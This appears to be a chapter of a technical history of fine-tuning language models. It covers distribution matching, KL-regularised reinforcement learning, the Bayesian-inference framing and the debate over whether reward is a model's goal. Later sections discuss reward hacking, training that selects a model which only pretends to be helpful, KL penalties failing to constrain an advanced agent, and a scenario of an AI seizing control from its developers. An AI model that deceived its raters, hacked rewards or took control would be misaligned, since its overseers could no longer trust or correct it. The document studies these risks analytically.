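Khalifa and colleagues also ran 17 experiments in which every text had to meet a condition, such as containing a given word. A reward is easy to write for such a condition, so they could compare their method with three reward-based ones. The first was a plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for meeting the condition, the second was the same policy gradient with P(x) as the reward, and the third was the penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues.

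When the condition was that the text contain the word "Paris", the plain policy gradient produced texts that began with a word or two and then repeated "Paris" over and over. The reward is the same for one "Paris" as for twenty, so it did not discourage repetition, and raising the word's probability everywhere is probably the easiest way to make sure it appears at least once. The penalised method and distribution matching both produced varied, news-like sentences about Paris.

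The second method is more revealing because it used the same function P as distribution matching, but as a score to maximise. Its sentences were fluent and mentioned Paris, but they varied little. Five variants of one news report about Donald Trump withdrawing from the Paris climate accord made up more than 7,000 of 10,000 samples. For "Vampire", all 10,000 samples were the same line of rules from a card game.

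The KL penalty didn't always prevent this. When the condition was a very positive tone, 4,418 of 10,000 samples from the penalised method were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were copies of a second sentence. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in 5 of the 17 experiments. This repetition is a better example than "Paris" of a failure that no single output shows, because the thank-you sentence is grammatical, positive and plausible, and a rater who saw it once would have no complaint. The story about the wedding parties describes a similar failure, but without published counts.

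Averaged over the 17 experiments, distribution matching stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the most varied output, while the penalised method met the conditions slightly more often. Each training step used 2,048 samples for distribution matching but 256 for the reward-based methods, which could explain some of the difference in stability. The sample sizes are unlikely to explain the repeated sentences under the second method, since maximising P should produce such repetition.

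These counts are fair evidence that a framing affects what researchers look for. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues printed identical samples for three different prompts without commenting on it, and a year later people who thought in terms of distributions were counting duplicates. Khalifa and colleagues wrote that earlier work had mostly measured repetition within a single text, and they added a measure of overlap between texts. However, that measure came from a 2018 benchmark for text generators, and they cite other researchers who had already documented poor variety. The share of women is a clearer case. Many people had reported social bias in language models before 2020, so distribution matching didn't lead anyone to the problem, but it let developers state the remedy as a number to train towards.

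In an appendix to the same paper, Khalifa and colleagues argue that a policy in reinforcement learning keeps some variety only because the network is too limited to concentrate on the single best output. They instead define success as matching the distribution itself, though they concede that this may be the wrong aim in translation, where one good output for each input can be enough.

### Borrowing the baseline

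The distributional policy gradient looks like the ordinary one with P(x)/π(x) in place of the reward, but Korbak and colleagues showed that it is not reinforcement learning with that ratio as the reward. The ratio depends on the model, so the gradient of its expected value has a second term, for the way the ratio itself changes as the model does. The corresponding term in KL-regularised reinforcement learning averages to zero and can be dropped, but this one does not average to zero.

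Averaging P(x)/π(x) over the model's own outputs means multiplying each ratio by π(x) and adding up the results. The π(x) cancels, leaving Z, the total of all the scores. Z is the same for every model that gives each text some probability, so maximising this average would not favour any such model over another.

The resemblance is still useful, because both gradients are noisy for similar reasons. Reinforcement learning practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting the average reward as a baseline. Korbak and colleagues did the same by subtracting Z, the average of the weights that act as rewards here. In the biography example, the starting weights of 1 and 9 become −0.8 and 7.2, so training pushes the model away from what it overproduces as well as towards what it lacks. When the model matches the target, both weights are zero. Without the baseline they would both be 1.8, and the pushes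 would cancel on average but not in any particular batch. Z also stays fixed throughout training, so it doesn't have to be estimated again as the policy changes, as the average reward in reinforcement learning does.

They tested the change on ten tasks with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. It lowered the variance of the gradient, brought the models closer to their target distributions and helped them meet the requirements slightly better. The gain was largest with small batches. On the task of including the word "amazing", the version with the baseline needed about a million samples to get the word into half its texts with batches of 256, and four million with batches of 2,048. The version without the baseline never reached half at the smaller batch size. A technique from reinforcement learning had noticeably reduced the computation needed for distribution matching, and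 people could use it without accepting that the goal was to maximise a reward.

On the four tasks that specified what share of outputs should have a given property, the researchers compared only the two versions of distribution matching, because they considered the reward-based methods not equipped to handle such requirements.

### Other divergences

Up to this point, researchers had usually chosen the target and the direction of the KL divergence together. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, separated the two choices. They derived one gradient formula for a whole family of divergences, in which only the weight on each sampled text changes. These are the weights for a text that the model produces 100 times too rarely or 100 times too often, measured from the weight at the right frequency (for total variation,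 from the midpoint of its jump there):

| Divergence | 100 times too rare | 100 times too common |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +3.9 | −0.7 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Training with the forward KL produces very large updates when the model samples a text to which it gives far less probability than the target does, so a few samples can dominate a batch. The reverse KL penalizes overproduced texts much more than the other three divergences do.

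On the tasks that required a particular word, training on the forward KL performed worst of the divergences tested, even when Go and colleagues measured the result by forward KL. They attribute this to noise in its weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, because forward KL still performed worse when larger batches reduced the noise. With a sentiment classifier as the reward, training on the reverse KL, which is equivalent to KL-regularised reinforcement learning, produced the most positive and least varied text. It scored well on reverse KL but badly on the other three measures. Jensen–Shannon was usually a good compromise. The ranking of the divergences on the sentiment task was the same for models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

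Some of the variety was lost because the network could not represent the target distribution exactly. When Go and colleagues chose a target that it could, training with the reverse KL first narrowed the output and then recovered the rest of the distribution.

In their gender experiment, they trained with each divergence to get biographies that all mentioned science and were half about women. The reverse KL gave the best results, though apparently with less variety. Because the target had the exponential form, training with the reverse KL was the same as penalised reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus. A reward-based method could therefore have competed in 2022. Korbak and colleagues left out this comparison because they thought of a reward as something a person writes for one text, and so they overlooked an option because of how they framed the problem.

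### Rare outputs and doubtful targets

Sampling from the model is a poor way to learn about texts it rarely writes. Khalifa and colleagues put the frequency of "Wikileaks" in GPT-2's output at about 8 in 100,000 texts. At the start of training, only about one in seven batches of 2,048 texts would contain the word, and every text in the other batches would have a weight of zero. Updating the frozen copy helps a great deal because each improvement makes the next useful sample more likely, and the printed samples from the finished model all mention Wikileaks. None of the printed samples from the penalised method mention it, but only about one in fifty of that method's batches of 256 texts would have contained the word.

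A model can miss the target distribution even when it is trained on genuine samples from it. Khalifa and colleagues spent about 48 hours generating a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them with ordinary supervised training. When the model best predicted held-out texts, only 56% of its output contained the word. Raising that figure meant memorising the training texts. Some of the gap between model and target therefore comes from limits on what the network can learn, and a better gradient wouldn't close that part.

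Developers also have to choose the target themselves. They could reasonably ask for 19% women, to match Wikipedia, or for 50%, and the method can be used for either. The features used to define the target are rough too. Khalifa and colleagues detected women by the share of female pronouns, and their word list for science included "student", while "queen" and "journalist" counted as business and politics. A model could match such a target exactly and still not write about the people its developers had in mind. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of gap reward hacking. Measuring divergence from the target cannot reveal it, because the faulty features are part of the target.

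## 2022: fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, and the argument over it

Distribution matching starts from a target distribution. The objective in KL-regularised reinforcement learning also has one, though people who used the method rarely discussed it. Ziegler and colleagues wrote it down in 2019 to check how much reward their optimiser was missing. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues interpreted this target as a Bayesian posterior, the prior updated by the evidence of the reward. They then argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. The researchers who replied mostly accepted the equations, but several rejected that conclusion.

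### The target hidden in the objective

The objective, written out as sums over all possible texts, is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The reward r(x) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantity in the denominator doesn't sum to one over all texts. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

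$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

The denominator is therefore Zπ*(x), and taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Any increase in the objective therefore comes from a proportional decrease in the reverse KL divergence from π*.

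Suppose a reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1. With β at 1, the exponential multiplies the probabilities of B and C by e, or about 2.72, and leaves A's unchanged. The results are 0.6, 0.82 and 0.27, and dividing each by their sum, 1.69, gives the target distribution.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
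| Target, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 0 | any share | the rest |

At β = 1, the target scores 0.52 on the objective and the unchanged reference model scores 0.40. A model that always answers B scores −0.20 because it has moved so far from the reference model, even though B has the highest reward.

However small β is, the penalty keeps B three times as likely as C, as in the reference model, whereas without it a model that always answers C is as good as any other that avoids A. This ratio holds only because B and C have exactly equal rewards. If C's reward were 1.1, the target would give C about 48% at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.01. The penalty preserves variety only when β is large compared with the differences in reward; otherwise the target itself is narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative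 Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* later developed this point.

### What the evidence is

Korbak and colleagues reach the same result from "control as inference", an older approach that treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. It introduces an imaginary yes-or-no variable, O, for whether an outcome is "optimal". With β set to 1 and rewards that are never positive, the probability that text x passes this test is exp(r(x)). Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of texts that pass:

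$$p(x\mid O=1)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x))}{p(O=1)}$$

The restriction on rewards is harmless, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the target. In the example, subtracting 1 makes the rewards for A, B and C −1, 0 and 0, so a developer could sample from the reference model, keep every B and C, and keep each A with probability 0.37. About 62% of the samples would remain, in proportions of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, which match the target in the table.

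Training a network to produce this distribution directly is a case of variational inference, in which a researcher approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution until it is as close as possible. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log p(O=1)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\exp(r(x))\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

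The right-hand side is the reinforcement learning objective with β = 1. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, and the gap between the two sides is the reverse KL divergence from the posterior.

"Evidence" is a slightly strained word for this, since nobody has observed that any text is optimal. A reward model gives a score, and the exponential turns the score into a probability by convention. Korbak and colleagues say that other conversions are possible. If a chatbot must never curse, they borrow the all-or-nothing kind of target from distribution matching, π₀(x)b(x)/Z, where b(x) is 0 for a text that contains a curse and 1 for any other text. (The paper prints the two values the wrong way round.)

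### A perfect reward and a single answer

The case against reinforcement learning starts from distribution collapse. Korbak and colleagues say collapse would happen even if training sampled every text equally often, so poor exploration is not the cause. They also distinguish it from reward hacking, because it would happen even with a perfect reward, and they still would not want a model that produced only the best text.

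The mathematical part of this argument is correct, but the last step is a claim about what people want. That claim is much more plausible for a task like storytelling, where people expect a different story each time, than for one like translation, where they may want only the best version. Korbak and colleagues concede this in a footnote but give two reasons to value a full distribution anyway. A model that spreads its probability can reveal how uncertain it is, and a model's single most probable output is often poor.

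Neither reason quite applies when the reward is perfect. The most probable output may be bad, but the output with the highest perfect reward is good by definition. Matching the target also wouldn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence, because the target multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor for how much raters like each text. A popular wrong answer can therefore end up more probable than an unpopular right one.

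The theorem also does not fully explain the examples of collapse. Korbak's forum version of the argument illustrates collapse with the model that kept repeating "Paris". But every text that mentioned Paris earned the full reward, so any mixture of those texts was consistent with the theory, and the repetition came from the path training took.

Korbak and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning avoids collapse only when the reward makes it equivalent to minimising a divergence. When each text is rewarded separately, a penalty that depends on the policy is the obvious way to get variety. But a developer could treat a batch of ten texts as one action and reward it for containing ten good and different answers. The optimal policy could then choose the batch deterministically and still give people a choice.

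### Modelling and inference

The Bayesian account divides fine-tuning into modelling, which means choosing the distribution that the finished model should have, and inference, which means finding a way to sample from it. The terms come from probabilistic programming, where a programmer describes a situation in probabilities and leaves the calculation to general-purpose software. A bad result can then mean either that the developers chose the wrong target or that training didn't reach the right one.

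This puts fine-tuning in the same family as methods that leave the network unchanged and alter how it generates text. The simplest is filtering, which discards unacceptable texts and tries again. Developers could use filtering to inspect a target distribution before training a model to match it. If they condition on a property that one text in 22,000 has, the target is about 10 nats from the reference model, and they would have to generate 22,000 texts on average for each one they kept. That is a lot of computation for a product but manageable for a test.

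Reinforcement learning researchers also separate the reward from the optimiser, so they too can ask which one failed. In the Bayesian version, the developer must also choose the reference model and β deliberately. When a reader of the forum post asked where researchers should put their effort, Korbak replied that modelling was the more neglected part, because people rarely thought of the target as something they could write down and analyse. He was saying fairly directly that a framing had steered attention away from the target.

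In practice, modeling and inference are harder to separate. An engineer who raises β because training is unstable solves an inference problem by changing the model of what people want. When the network can't represent the target exactly, the direction of the divergence determines which parts of the target it misses.

### The "double dissociation"

Korbak and colleagues take their last argument from neuropsychology. If one patient can recognise faces but not objects, and another can recognise objects but not faces, the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. In fine-tuning, they say, maximising reward without a KL term produces degenerate text, while distribution matching and supervised training minimise a KL divergence without reinforcement learning and work well. They conclude that KL-regularised reinforcement learning succeeds because it minimises the divergence, not because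 it maximises reward.

The first half of this claim is too strong. Gao and colleagues switched the KL penalty off in most of their runs, and their models improved for some time before they got worse. Korbak replied to a similar point on the forum that early stopping and PPO's limits on each update are implicit KL penalties. That is fair, but if every method that changes the model only a little counts as minimising a divergence, it is hard to imagine a counterexample.

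The second half shows that a developer can define a good target without a reward. But when a reward does define the target, it still matters, because if the developer kept the KL term and removed the reward, the target would be the reference model and training would change nothing. Distribution matching works without a reward because the developer supplies the missing information in another form, such as a list of required features.

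Some evidence was also awkward for the Bayesian account. Korbak and colleagues say it explains how KL-regularised reinforcement learning keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model. Two years earlier, Khalifa and colleagues had used that method and got thousands of copies of one thank-you sentence. A Bayesian can call this a failure of inference, since the target distribution may have been varied even though the trained model was not. But then the theory explains the target's variety and leaves open whether real models keep it.

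Korbak and other colleagues were more conciliatory in their companion paper on distribution matching, where they described KL-regularised reinforcement learning as belonging to both traditions.

### The argument on the forum

Korbak's post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Paul Christiano, who had told janus about the wedding parties, replied that he broadly agreed with the Bayesian description and valued the distinction between modelling and inference. But he thought a model should often converge on one answer, because "the optimal action is not random". He suggested that a developer who wanted ten different answers could reward variety, for instance by asking for a solution on the assumption that all the earlier attempts had failed. He considered staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack", and saw no reason why web text would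 be a good guide to how varied the ten answers should be.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose that exactly one of two methods solves a problem, and that there is a 60% chance it is method A. With one attempt, a model that always picks A succeeds 60% of the time, while a model that randomly picks A 60% of the time and B otherwise succeeds only 52% of the time. With two independent attempts, the random model succeeds 76% of the time, and the model that always picks A still succeeds 60% of the time. But a model that remembers its first attempt can try A and then B and always succeed, so randomness helps here only if the model can't remember what it has tried.

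Another commenter disagreed about the penalty and thought it very important that the trained model correspond to some conditional of the original, meaning the original distribution restricted to texts that meet a condition. This person wrote that Christiano probably expected people to eventually be able to give good feedback even on whether a model was telling the truth. Someone who doubted that would want to stay near existing data as protection against bad feedback. And if the aim is to predict the world well, that aim is itself a reason to stay close to the data, and feedback only selects which predictions to make.

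Korbak similarly defended the prior, arguing that web text already contains much human knowledge, reasoning and values, so fine-tuning may need to adjust the prior only slightly. A reward model then has to be accurate only for texts like those it has seen. He added that "if you're a Bayesian, you shouldn't trust your reward model blindly".

Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the over-optimisation study with Gao, took a more practical view. As long as developers changed their models only slightly, he expected any reasonable method to work if it raised the reward and controlled how far the policy moved. He thought the explicit penalty could be dropped if PPO was tuned well. Korbak found this plausible, but said such methods could still be seen as updating a prior.

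That is only loosely true, because early stopping limits how far the model moves but doesn't take it to the posterior. A toy model of the worked example has one adjustable number for each of the three answers and follows the exact policy gradient with no penalty. An answer's number rises faster if the model already gives that answer often, so B pulls ahead of C although their rewards are equal. When A has fallen to 36%, B has 52% and C has 12%, compared with 48% and 16% in the Bayesian target. When A has fallen to 1%, B has 95% and C has 4%, whereas a Bayesian update that left A at 1% would give C about 25%.

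Another commenter thought Korbak had never really justified the claim that collapse is bad. Collapse is obviously bad if the output is degenerate or if learning stalls, but collapse to the best output might be fine. On this view, the KL term was an "optimisation hack". Its success might mean that people had wanted a varied distribution all along, or just that the term was useful for the models of the time, and only experiments could settle which.

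The same commenter asked about models that query a search engine or talk to a person. Korbak replied that such a model has a separate distribution over actions for each situation, and that each distribution would probably collapse to a single best action, which is arguably what one wants from an agent. So he thought the disagreement came down "to a philosophical difference" over whether a language model is meant to decide how to act in the world or to model a probability distribution over texts.

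This thread is a good test of the strong form of the thesis, that theory determines what counts as a failure, because the participants shared the equations but disagreed about whether a model that gives only one answer has failed. It doesn't support a simple version of that thesis, since Christiano accepted most of the Bayesian framing and still wanted a single answer. The participants' intended uses for the model predict their verdicts better than their framings do, and Korbak more or less said so himself. The proposed remedies do follow the framings fairly closely. People who start from rewards tend to suggest adding variety to the reward, while people who start from distributions tend to suggest protecting the prior.

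### Acting in an uncertain world

In Levine's account, the two descriptions match exactly when each action has only one possible result, but only through a variational approximation when results depend on chance. Writing text is a special case where the match is exact, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result.

KL-regularised reinforcement learning and filtering episodes by reward can produce very different behaviour. Suppose a model can take a safe action that earns 1, or a gamble that earns 5 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. If the reference model picks each option half the time and β is 1, KL-regularised reinforcement learning reduces the gamble's share to 38%. If a developer instead samples complete episodes, rewards included, and keeps them in proportion to the exponential of the reward, 85% of the surviving episodes are gambles,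 and 94% of those gambles paid off. A model that copied these episodes would gamble most of the time and usually lose, because the gamble would still pay off only 10% of the time. Korbak described the same problem in another forum comment as an "optimism bias", in which an agent in effect assumes that the best next state will always follow.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) had already made a deeper criticism of control as inference. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn what its actions do, and some actions are worth trying for the information alone. The inference framework leaves this out because it uses the agent's average estimate of each reward and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

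Their simplest example has N actions. One gives a reward of 1, one has an unknown reward that is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and the rest give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries the unknown action once and then knows which action is best. It loses at most 3, and 1.5 on average. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the inference framework, gives the unknown action an estimated value of zero, so it rarely chooses that action over the many that give almost 1. Its expected loss grows at least in proportion to N. Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, loses 2 on average regardless of N.

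O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern in a harder task, in which an agent moves down a square grid and finds a reward only if it steps right every time. Each step right carries a small penalty, so the agent gets no positive reward until the end. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moved at random would find the reward about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, and so did K-learning, a version of the inference approach that adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Soft Q-learning performed poorly, whether it used exact tables or small neural networks.

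They warn that words such as "optimality" and "posterior" can suggest that the framework deals with uncertainty about the environment. Its "posterior" generally has little to do with the probability the agent should assign to an action being best. They also object to reverse KL, because a policy that minimises it may never try an action that has some chance of being the best.

The warning applies to fine-tuning too. The formula for π* treats the reward as known, so the exponential multiplies the probabilities of two texts with the same score by the same factor, even if one resembles thousands of the reward model's training examples and the other resembles none. The formula therefore follows Korbak's advice not to trust the reward model blindly only in the crude sense that it limits the influence of every score equally. K-learning's remedy would be a poor fit, since a bonus for uncertainty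 makes sense only if the agent later learns whether its guess was right. A language model trained against a fixed reward model never gets that feedback, and the bonus would push it towards texts where the scores are least reliable.

### Error in the reward

Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, but they acknowledge problems with it. It is open to reward hacking, and its training data reflect who the raters were, typically contractors in the United States or Southeast Asia. Raters and researchers agreed only 77% of the time in one project and 63% in another, and Korbak and colleagues write that this much disagreement makes the idea of a single true reward doubtful. The Bayesian framing assigns these problems to modelling, but its formula has no term for them because r(x) is a single number for each text.

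They also mention an observation that their theory doesn't explain. During training, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Part of an explanation follows from the target itself. For small updates, the target's average reward exceeds the reference model's by about σ²/β, where σ² is the variance of the reward under the reference model, and the divergence is about σ²/2β². Eliminating β gives

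$$\text{gain in reward}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

In the example with β = 1, the formula predicts a gain of 0.241, and the actual gain is 0.244. But the formula compares the ideal end points for different values of β, whereas the experiments followed single training runs toward one end point. The Bayesian account doesn't describe that path. It also gives little guidance on practical settings such as β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

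Later work tested the view that staying close to the prior protects against a bad reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that KL looks like a cautious choice because it can be large when the new model fairly often takes an action that the original almost never takes, even if simpler measures of distance barely change. But the divergence can still be small compared with the gain in reward. Suppose a model moves 1% of its output onto a text that the reference model writes once in a billion times. The divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If the reward model mistakenly gives that text a score of 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10, even though the other 99% of the output is no better.

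*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a general version of this. If very large errors in the reward are rare enough, a weaker KL penalty lets the optimal policy achieve arbitrarily large real benefit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the model they started from.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raises a different problem, for cases where the reference model is a good Bayesian predictor of a trustworthy person. In unfamiliar situations, such a predictor is uncertain about what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many actions, including bad ones. An advanced agent can then move towards a bad action with little increase in KL divergence. The paper concludes that the KL constraint can no longer reliably control such an agent. Both results weaken the case for relying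 on the prior when feedback is poor, though neither refutes the more modest claim that a penalty helps while models change only a little.

### Which condition did training select?

The Bayesian framing also drew attention to the risk that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to imitate an author who only pretends to be helpful. Suppose that A, B and C in the worked example are kinds of author that the reference model can imitate, where A is unhelpful, B is sincerely helpful, and C only pretends to be helpful. If raters can't tell B's answers from C's, both earn a reward of 1. With β at 0.1, training raises C's share from 10% to 25%. The odds between B and C stay at three to one at any β above zero, because the reward is equally consistent with both. Only the prior favours B, and training with no penalty would remove the prior's influence.

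In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) hope to get useful work from models that only predict text, by choosing what the models predict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback might be a flexible way to do this, with the reward serving as the condition. But they worry that training a model to be helpful might select the condition "This is a very helpful AI", "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", or just "The following text is helpful", all of which are consistent with a high reward.

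Safety researchers had worried about deceptive AI agents well before 2022. The Bayesian framing added the possibility that a pure predictor, with no aims of its own, could be dangerous because it accurately predicts the output of something deceptive. Someone who thinks only in terms of reward has little reason to look for this failure, since a sincere helper and one that only pretends to help get the same reward. The equivalence proof doesn't help distinguish them either, because it concerns the probabilities of texts that the reward has scored, and the two helpers would behave differently in situations that training never covered.

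All this assumes that the trained model is still a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and consider it plausible but uncertain. They describe two ways it could fail. First, a model that predicts people must already have some machinery for pursuing goals, because people pursue goals, and training might keep that machinery and discard the rest of the predictor. Second, the right condition might be so complicated to store in the network that training would find a simpler solution, an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself what earns reward. Mixing in more pretraining or adding a KL penalty might help prevent the first failure by forcing the model to remain a good general predictor.

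*Interactions with other approaches*, a chapter also published as a forum post, applies the equivalence result directly. It argues that if the result holds in practice, a KL penalty is a good way to make the hypothesis true. According to the chapter, the formal result probably doesn't cover early stopping, though the practical difference is probably small. One reader of the post asked whether developers use such weak penalties that training resembles an update on data in which every example appears 50 times. The formula makes this comparison exact, since dividing β by 50 raises the likelihood to the 50th power, as if each text had to pass 50 independent tests.

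The same chapter gives advice on choosing rewards. A reward of 1 whenever a picture contains a cat corresponds to an obvious condition, but a reward for beauty doesn't, because the model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, whatever this particular rater finds beautiful, or a flatterer who wants the rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, the exponential then undoes the logarithm, and the target is an ordinary Bayesian update on the property. Where this isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward to limit how far it can move the model from the prior.

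They also noticed that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to lose variety in a way the equivalence result doesn't predict, and took this as a sign that real training might also depart from the theory in more dangerous ways. But they didn't think safety researchers needed to work on the loss of variety itself. They expected other developers to fix it, and thought it might even be desirable, since a model that spreads its probability too widely will often write things no human would.

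## 2022 to 2026: is reward a goal or a training signal?

The argument over Bayesian inference was about whether to describe fine-tuning as reinforcement learning at all. In July 2022, Alex Turner, a safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, started a separate argument among people who accepted that description. He thought most of them had misunderstood what a reward does. In his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he advised them to worry less about models that pursue reward, but by 2026 there was fair evidence that such models exist.

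### Two claims

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Given a choice between a pizza and the reward signal that normally follows a pizza, it takes the signal. The agent need not have an explicit concept of reward. Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents, so trained models will not mainly value reward. He also claims that reward is a signal that determines how the network's parameters change, not a statement of how good an outcome is.

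The second claim fits the policy gradient well, because reward appears in that formula only as a number that multiplies each update. Training strengthens whatever computation produced a high-scoring text, and the update doesn't require the network to represent reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought into the network.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were presumably about trash and cans. The robot may later work out that the button changes it. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, since training has never strengthened a decision to seek button presses. A robot that cared about trash might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button instead and put away less trash.

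But the robot might have thought early on, "if putting trash away leads to reward, then put trash away", and training would have strengthened the part about reward too. Turner answered in 2022 that one could equally imagine a robot in a blue room thinking about how to make the walls blue, and he asked why anyone would consider either thought.

### Theorems and evolution

Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to converge to a policy that maximises reward. Turner objects that the proofs assume an impossible amount of exploration. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how promising each state is and raises the value of every state that leads to a large reward. An agent that followed this table would eventually cross the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. But a real agent would quickly destroy itself if it tried every action even once, so the theorems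 don't apply to real agents.

The same gap exists for language models. Suppose a model often gives two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and about once in a billion samples gives a third answer that earns 100. The optimal policy always gives the third answer. But a training run of a million samples has about one chance in a thousand of producing it, so the model will almost certainly settle on the first. The theorem about distribution collapse also describes the optimal policy, so it may not describe the model that a training run produces.

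Others argued that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people's ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people don't generally try to have as many children as they can.

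He concluded from this that there had never been good reason to expect wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, unless someone could explain how training would strengthen thoughts about getting the signal. He also urged researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise, since he thought training would not produce an agent that maximised the objective. He wanted them to ask instead: "How do we grow good cognition inside of the trained agent?"

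Ordinary reward hacking can occur whether reward is a model's goal or only a training signal. GPT-2 didn't need a concept of reward to learn to write gibberish that a sentiment classifier scored highly, and the over-optimisation curves would look the same either way.

### Whose target?

Many of the replies accepted Turner's picture of training but objected to his title. One commenter distinguished the target of the algorithm, which is reward, from the target of the policy it trains, which may be something else. The commenter thought most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked in those terms. People don't aim at genetic fitness, but it would be odd to conclude that biologists misunderstand evolution because they describe it as optimising fitness. Turner conceded that he had read one prominent paper uncharitably. He still thought that confusing the two targets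 was a common mistake, one he had made himself throughout his doctorate.

The same commenter pointed out that an intelligent policy will know about reward, just as it knows other facts about machine learning, and may often think about it as a means to other ends. If reward can become a strong instrumental goal, it is at least plausible as a final goal.

Another commenter argued that the people who design the algorithms do want systems that maximise reward, and keep the methods that come closest. The commenter expected a policy trained with Dreamer, an algorithm whose developers had pushed hard for performance, to look more like a reward maximiser than a policy that researchers had trained only to study it. Turner agreed that this pressure was worth pointing out but thought it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

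Turner's argument is weaker for agents that plan. If a program searches through possible futures and picks the one with the most reward, then reward is fairly plainly its target. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO, which don't search this way. But even planners often aim at something slightly different from reward. As one commenter noted, the game-playing program AlphaZero mostly judges imagined positions by a learned estimate of their value, and uses the true result only when a game is about to end.

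One sceptic compared the question to asking whether gradient descent converges, because both answers depend on the setup. That was probably the best reply, given what Turner later decided he had missed.

### "Reward" and "agent"

Turner came to think vocabulary was part of the problem. He proposed replacing "reward" with "reinforcement", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the model will seek. He also proposed replacing "agent" with "policy". Calling a trained network an agent before anyone has examined how it works is, he wrote, like a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". Researchers were already using "agent" in 1995, so they can't have chosen it based on knowledge of modern networks. This resembles Kuhn's claim that people with different theories mean different things by the same words, except that here the word itself may have suggested the theory.

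The replacement terms also have problems. In psychology, "negative reinforcement" means taking away something unpleasant, so a penalty would have to be called a "punishment", which is as loaded as "reward". One reader thought "agent" was partly justified because feedback in reinforcement learning often arrives only after many steps, which leaves more room for general goals to develop than next-token prediction does. Others preferred to keep the existing terms and correct bad inferences as they came up.

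They had a real case to argue about. Ajeya Cotra had described how an AI called Alex, trained with human feedback, might eventually take control from its developers, because an uprising would maximise reward under most interpretations of the word. Turner thought this relied heavily on the word "reward", and that without it there was less reason to single out that long-term goal. Another researcher disagreed, and said that one could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would stand. (This researcher had other doubts about it, and thought very basic countermeasures might be enough to prevent the takeover.)

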